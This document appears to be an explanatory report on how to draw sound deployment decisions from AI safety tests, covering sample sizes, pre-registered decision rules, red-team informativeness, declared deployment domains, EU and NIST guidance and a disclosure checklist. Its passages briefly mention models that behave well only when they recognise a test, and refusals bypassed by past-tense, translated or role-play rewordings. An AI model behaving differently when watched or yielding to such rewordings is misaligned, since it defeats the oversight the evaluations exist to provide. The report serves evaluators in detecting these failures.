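If the company would accept a rate of up to 3%, it can release the assistant without any payment tests, because the whole range is below its limit. If its limit is 1%, it can't decide yet, because the true rate could be on either side. If its limit is 0.1%, the evidence is sufficient to decide against release, because the whole range is above the limit. The data and the gap in support are the same in all three cases. In general, if the range runs from l to u and the limit is t, support is adequate when u ≤ t or l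 > t.

Mukundan and colleagues recommend a similar test to regulators. When the evidence supports only a range of values, regulators would check whether the proposed action is justified at every value in the range, and restrict the uses for which it is justified at only some of them.

This approach also helps evaluators decide what to test next. At the estimated medical failure rate, the system could fail 45% of the time on payments before the overall rate reached 1%. But because of sampling error, the true medical failure rate could be high enough to put the overall rate above 1% even if the system never failed on payments. A company with a 1% limit therefore needs to test more medical prompts before it can decide.

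But the overall rate may be the wrong quantity. If the company also requires that at most 5% of payments fail, the range for the payment failure rate is still 0 to 100%, no matter how few payments the company allows.

### Setting the standard from the costs

Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one, and let O₀ be the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost when the odds after the test are at most 1/L. The test multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio Λ, so the requirement is

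Λ ≤ 1/(L · O₀).

Suppose an unsafe model fails 1% of the time, a safe one fails 0.5% of the time, and a model is equally likely to be either before testing. If it passes 520 independent prompts from the deployment mix without a failure, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is (0.99/0.995)^520, or about 0.07. That is enough to justify release if an unsafe release is ten times as bad as a delay, since the ratio must then be at most 0.1. If it is a hundred times as bad, the ratio must be at most 0.01, which takes 915 prompts without a failure.

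### The case for fixed cut-offs

A standard that depends on the decision is easy to manipulate. In the last example, a company could claim that, before the test, its model was nine times as likely to be safe as unsafe. It would then need 478 clean prompts instead of 915, so its 520 would be enough. It could also raise its limit from 1% to 3% after seeing the range. Either choice might be reasonable, but a company that wants to release its model has a motive to justify either one.

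Fixed cut-offs leave less room for this. Kaur compares AI evaluation with medicine, where disasters such as thalidomide led to requirements that trials be large enough and registered in advance. Kaur recommends that AI evaluators register the types of harm, the rates they aim to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria before anyone decides about deployment. Because OpenAI registered its replay study, readers can see that the study's main hypothesis failed.

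But bad evidence can meet a cut-off for a single diagnostic. The running example would meet a minimum effective sample size of 1,000, since its effective sample size is 1,900 even if payments make up 90% of the deployment. A cut-off can also be hard to transfer to other tests. For example, there is no particular reason to use Landesberg and Narayan's coverage threshold of 0.70 for a test of a different size.

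A fixed rule can also block a release when the evidence favours it. Suppose a company stops a release if it sees even one failure in 520 prompts. An unsafe model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times on average, and a safe one with a 0.5% rate two or three times. By Kaur's formula, seeing exactly one failure therefore multiplies the odds that the model is safe by about seven. The rule makes sense only for failures so severe that the company would not accept even one.

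It is better to fix the decision rule in advance than to fix a cut-off for one diagnostic. For example, the company could commit to releasing the assistant only if the upper end of the 95% range is below 1%, counting every untested payment as a failure. A gap in support would then count against release in proportion to its size, and nobody could move the limit unnoticed. If the evaluators later found a mistake in the rule, they could correct it and publish the results under both versions.

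### Three conditions for a safety claim

Kaur sets three conditions for drawing conclusions about deployment from a test:

- Statistical sufficiency: the test is large enough to detect the differences that matter.
- Distributional validity: the test inputs represent those in the deployment.
- Structural generalisation: a model passes because it is safe in general, and not because it has learned to handle these particular prompts.

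Kaur calculated the statistical power of eight evaluation suites to see how far current practice is from the first condition. The probability of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% ranged from 15% for a suite of 250 prompts to 59% for one of 2,100. None reached the usual standard of 80%. If the starting rate was 8%, half of the suites were large enough to detect a halving.

Kaur assumed these failure rates, and the suites measure different things. The smallest, XSTest, checks whether models refuse harmless requests, and the largest, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions. The results therefore show what suites of these sizes could detect, but do not rank the suites by quality.

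Putting an upper bound on one model's failure rate takes fewer prompts than comparing two models' rates. The table shows how many clean, independent results Kaur requires for each claim. In the rows about odds, the alternative is a model with half the failure rate.

| Claim | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of this rate have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
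| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds of this rate have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds of this rate have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Evaluators don't know the true rate, so they should use the column for the rate that would change their decision.

All these numbers concern the first condition. That condition alone supports claims only about the mix of prompts tested, so a claim about the deployment also requires the second condition.

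The third condition determines whether the claim extends to new wordings and new kinds of attack. A model that refuses a dangerous request may answer it when it is phrased in the past tense, translated into another language or made part of a role play. Kaur recommends reporting how consistently the model responds to such variations, and how often it resists kinds of attack that were not in the original test. Kaur judges that existing programmes, such as those of AISI and the evaluator METR, address this condition more directly than the other two.

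### When a red team finds nothing

Kaur's method also helps when a red team searches for failures and finds none. The result is informative only if the team would probably have found a failure in an unsafe model and probably not in an acceptable one. If the probabilities of finding a failure are 90% and 10% respectively, one unsuccessful search divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, because (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) = 1/9. If both probabilities are 90%, the search provides no evidence either way, despite the team's high success rate.

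To estimate the first probability, evaluators can give the team a model they know is unsafe. For the assistant, this could be a version trained to skip the check on the recipient's name. If the team finds the flaw in only two of ten searches, its failure to find one in the real product is weak evidence that the product is safe. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but rarely report how often their testers find the flaws. An artificial flaw may also be easier to find than a natural one, which would make the team look more effective than it is.

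Each search counts as one trial, however many prompts it includes. If an expert sends 100 prompts and bases each one on the answer to the last, the prompts are not independent tests.

### The tested domain as part of the claim

To judge whether test inputs represent the deployment, evaluators need to know what inputs the deployment will contain. They can always assume a mix, such as 45% chat, 45% medical questions and 10% payments, but Mukundan and colleagues argue that a probability distribution over inputs is not by itself a justified model of the deployment. What users type next depends on their own choices, the model's responses, the interface and the work they are doing, and past conversations alone cannot determine it.

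If nobody can defend the assumed mix of requests, reweighting gives a precise estimate for a deployment that may not exist. The running example's estimate of 0.55% for chat and medical requests assumes equal numbers of each. If medical requests could make up between 30% and 80% of that total, the same test results would give estimates from about 0.37% to 0.82%. Evaluators can then check whether the decision is the same across that range, as they would for any other uncertainty.

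Mukundan and colleagues accept that a narrow, well-defined workflow may justify a single distribution. Otherwise, they recommend testing a range of plausible scenarios and making narrower claims. In either case, they want regulators to require explicit boundaries for the tasks, users, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions that a claim covers.

In automated driving, such boundaries define a vehicle's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to drive, such as certain roads, areas, weather and traffic. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that specifying the domain is "part of the claim itself". Good results on dry city streets in daylight support a claim about those conditions, and extending that claim to snow requires further evidence.

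Public driving data from the United States illustrate the problem. Companies that tested autonomous vehicles in California reported their mileage and their "disengagements", when the automated system stops driving or a human takes over. A low rate of disengagements per mile could mean that the system was good or that the company chose easy roads. Federal crash reports don't include the distance driven, and a larger fleet will tend to have more crashes even if each vehicle is equally safe.

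Lin and colleagues consider a study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo vehicles stronger evidence, because it compared crashes per mile with benchmarks for human drivers. The study's conclusions still apply only to the kinds of roads and conditions the researchers matched. Lin and colleagues offer a conceptual argument and no new data, so it remains untested whether declaring a domain leads to better decisions about other AI systems.

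The company could declare that its assistant's domain is chat and medical questions in English, from adults using the company's app, with one version of the model and no payment tool. It can enforce the last two conditions itself but has less control over the others, because a child may borrow a phone or a user may switch to French. If 2% of requests still fall outside the domain, they could raise the overall failure rate by up to 2 percentage points. The evaluators should either include that increase in the range or show that the assistant refuses such requests.

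### What official texts require

The most specific official text on external validity is the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says companies that sign will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than if they prove compliance in other ways. The chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones, and focuses on large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

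Signatories must ensure that their evaluations have external validity, meaning that the results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. They may show this by documenting the test environment, its diversity and how it differs from real use. The definition sets no minimum overlap or sample size.

Signatories must also match the expected context of use, for example by giving the model equivalent tools, including those in planned products. If a payment tool affected one of the risks the chapter covers, testing the model on 10,000 prompts without the tool would not meet this requirement.

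Under the chapter, signatories define measurable levels of risk in advance and justify how they will use them. They then judge how large a safety margin to apply, given the limits of their tests and the past accuracy of similar assessments. A company that relied on replay could base part of its margin on the GPT-5.4 forecasts, nine of which were too low by more than a factor of 1.5.

In a report to the EU's AI Office, signatories must also state their assumptions about how people will use the model and the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold. They must update the report if the model gains tools that materially change what it can do, or if something materially undermines the external validity of the tests.

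American guidance is voluntary too. Mukundan and colleagues describe a playbook from NIST, the US standards agency, that treats external validity as a separate question. The playbook recommends documenting assumptions and responding when people use a system outside its validated conditions. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until March 2026 on a draft guide to benchmark tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed out a gap between AI agents' benchmark scores and their results in deployment.

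According to the trade publication Executive Gov, a separate NIST report distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on a broader population of similar questions. This is a step towards generalisation, but questions similar to a benchmark's may still differ from the questions users ask.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluators, has published best practices for automated evaluations, but they do not cover how to interpret results and so do not address this problem.

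### What a report should disclose

In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of failures and the exact number of trials for a harm rate. None included enough information to tell how far the trials were independent. Kaur proposes a reporting template for tests that find no failures, and Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" that states the assumptions behind a comparison. With the problems found in replay, simulation and reweighting added, a report should disclose at least the following:

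| Item | Error it would expose |
|---|---|
| The failure, model version, users, tools and period that the claim covers | Presenting a rate for chat and medical questions as the rate for the whole product |
| The assumed deployment mix and the evidence for it | Reweighting precisely to a mix that somebody invented |
| The share of the deployment with no test data, and the reason for the gap | Assuming without saying so that payments fail as often as everything else |
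| Results and sample sizes for each category, including any discarded data | Hiding poor medical results in a good average, or trimming away the risky requests |
| The effective sample size and the largest weights | Treating an estimate that depends on five failures as if it came from 10,000 equally useful tests |
| Exact numbers of failures and independent trials, and attempts per prompt | Counting 25 variations of one prompt as 25 separate tests |
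| The grader's error rates, checked on the new model's responses | Mistaking a grader's false alarms for failures, or missing failures that the grader overlooks |
| Which parts of the environment were simulated, and how well they matched real ones | Recording a success when the real command would have erased a database |
| How often the model recognised the test, with a baseline from real use | Relying on good behaviour that occurs only in tests |
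| The decision rule, its date and any later changes | Raising the acceptable failure rate after seeing the results |
| The changes that would make the estimate invalid | Reusing an old failure rate after adding a new tool |
| Who controlled the data and chose the comparison | Overlooking a developer's choice of a weak rival |

Outsiders can't easily verify many of these items. The developer usually has the best records of how people use the system and where it fails, but it also has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues suggest external audits, independent replication and controlled access to the data. They also advise developers to decide before launch what to record, because evaluators may be unable to recover information about use and failures that nobody collected at the time.
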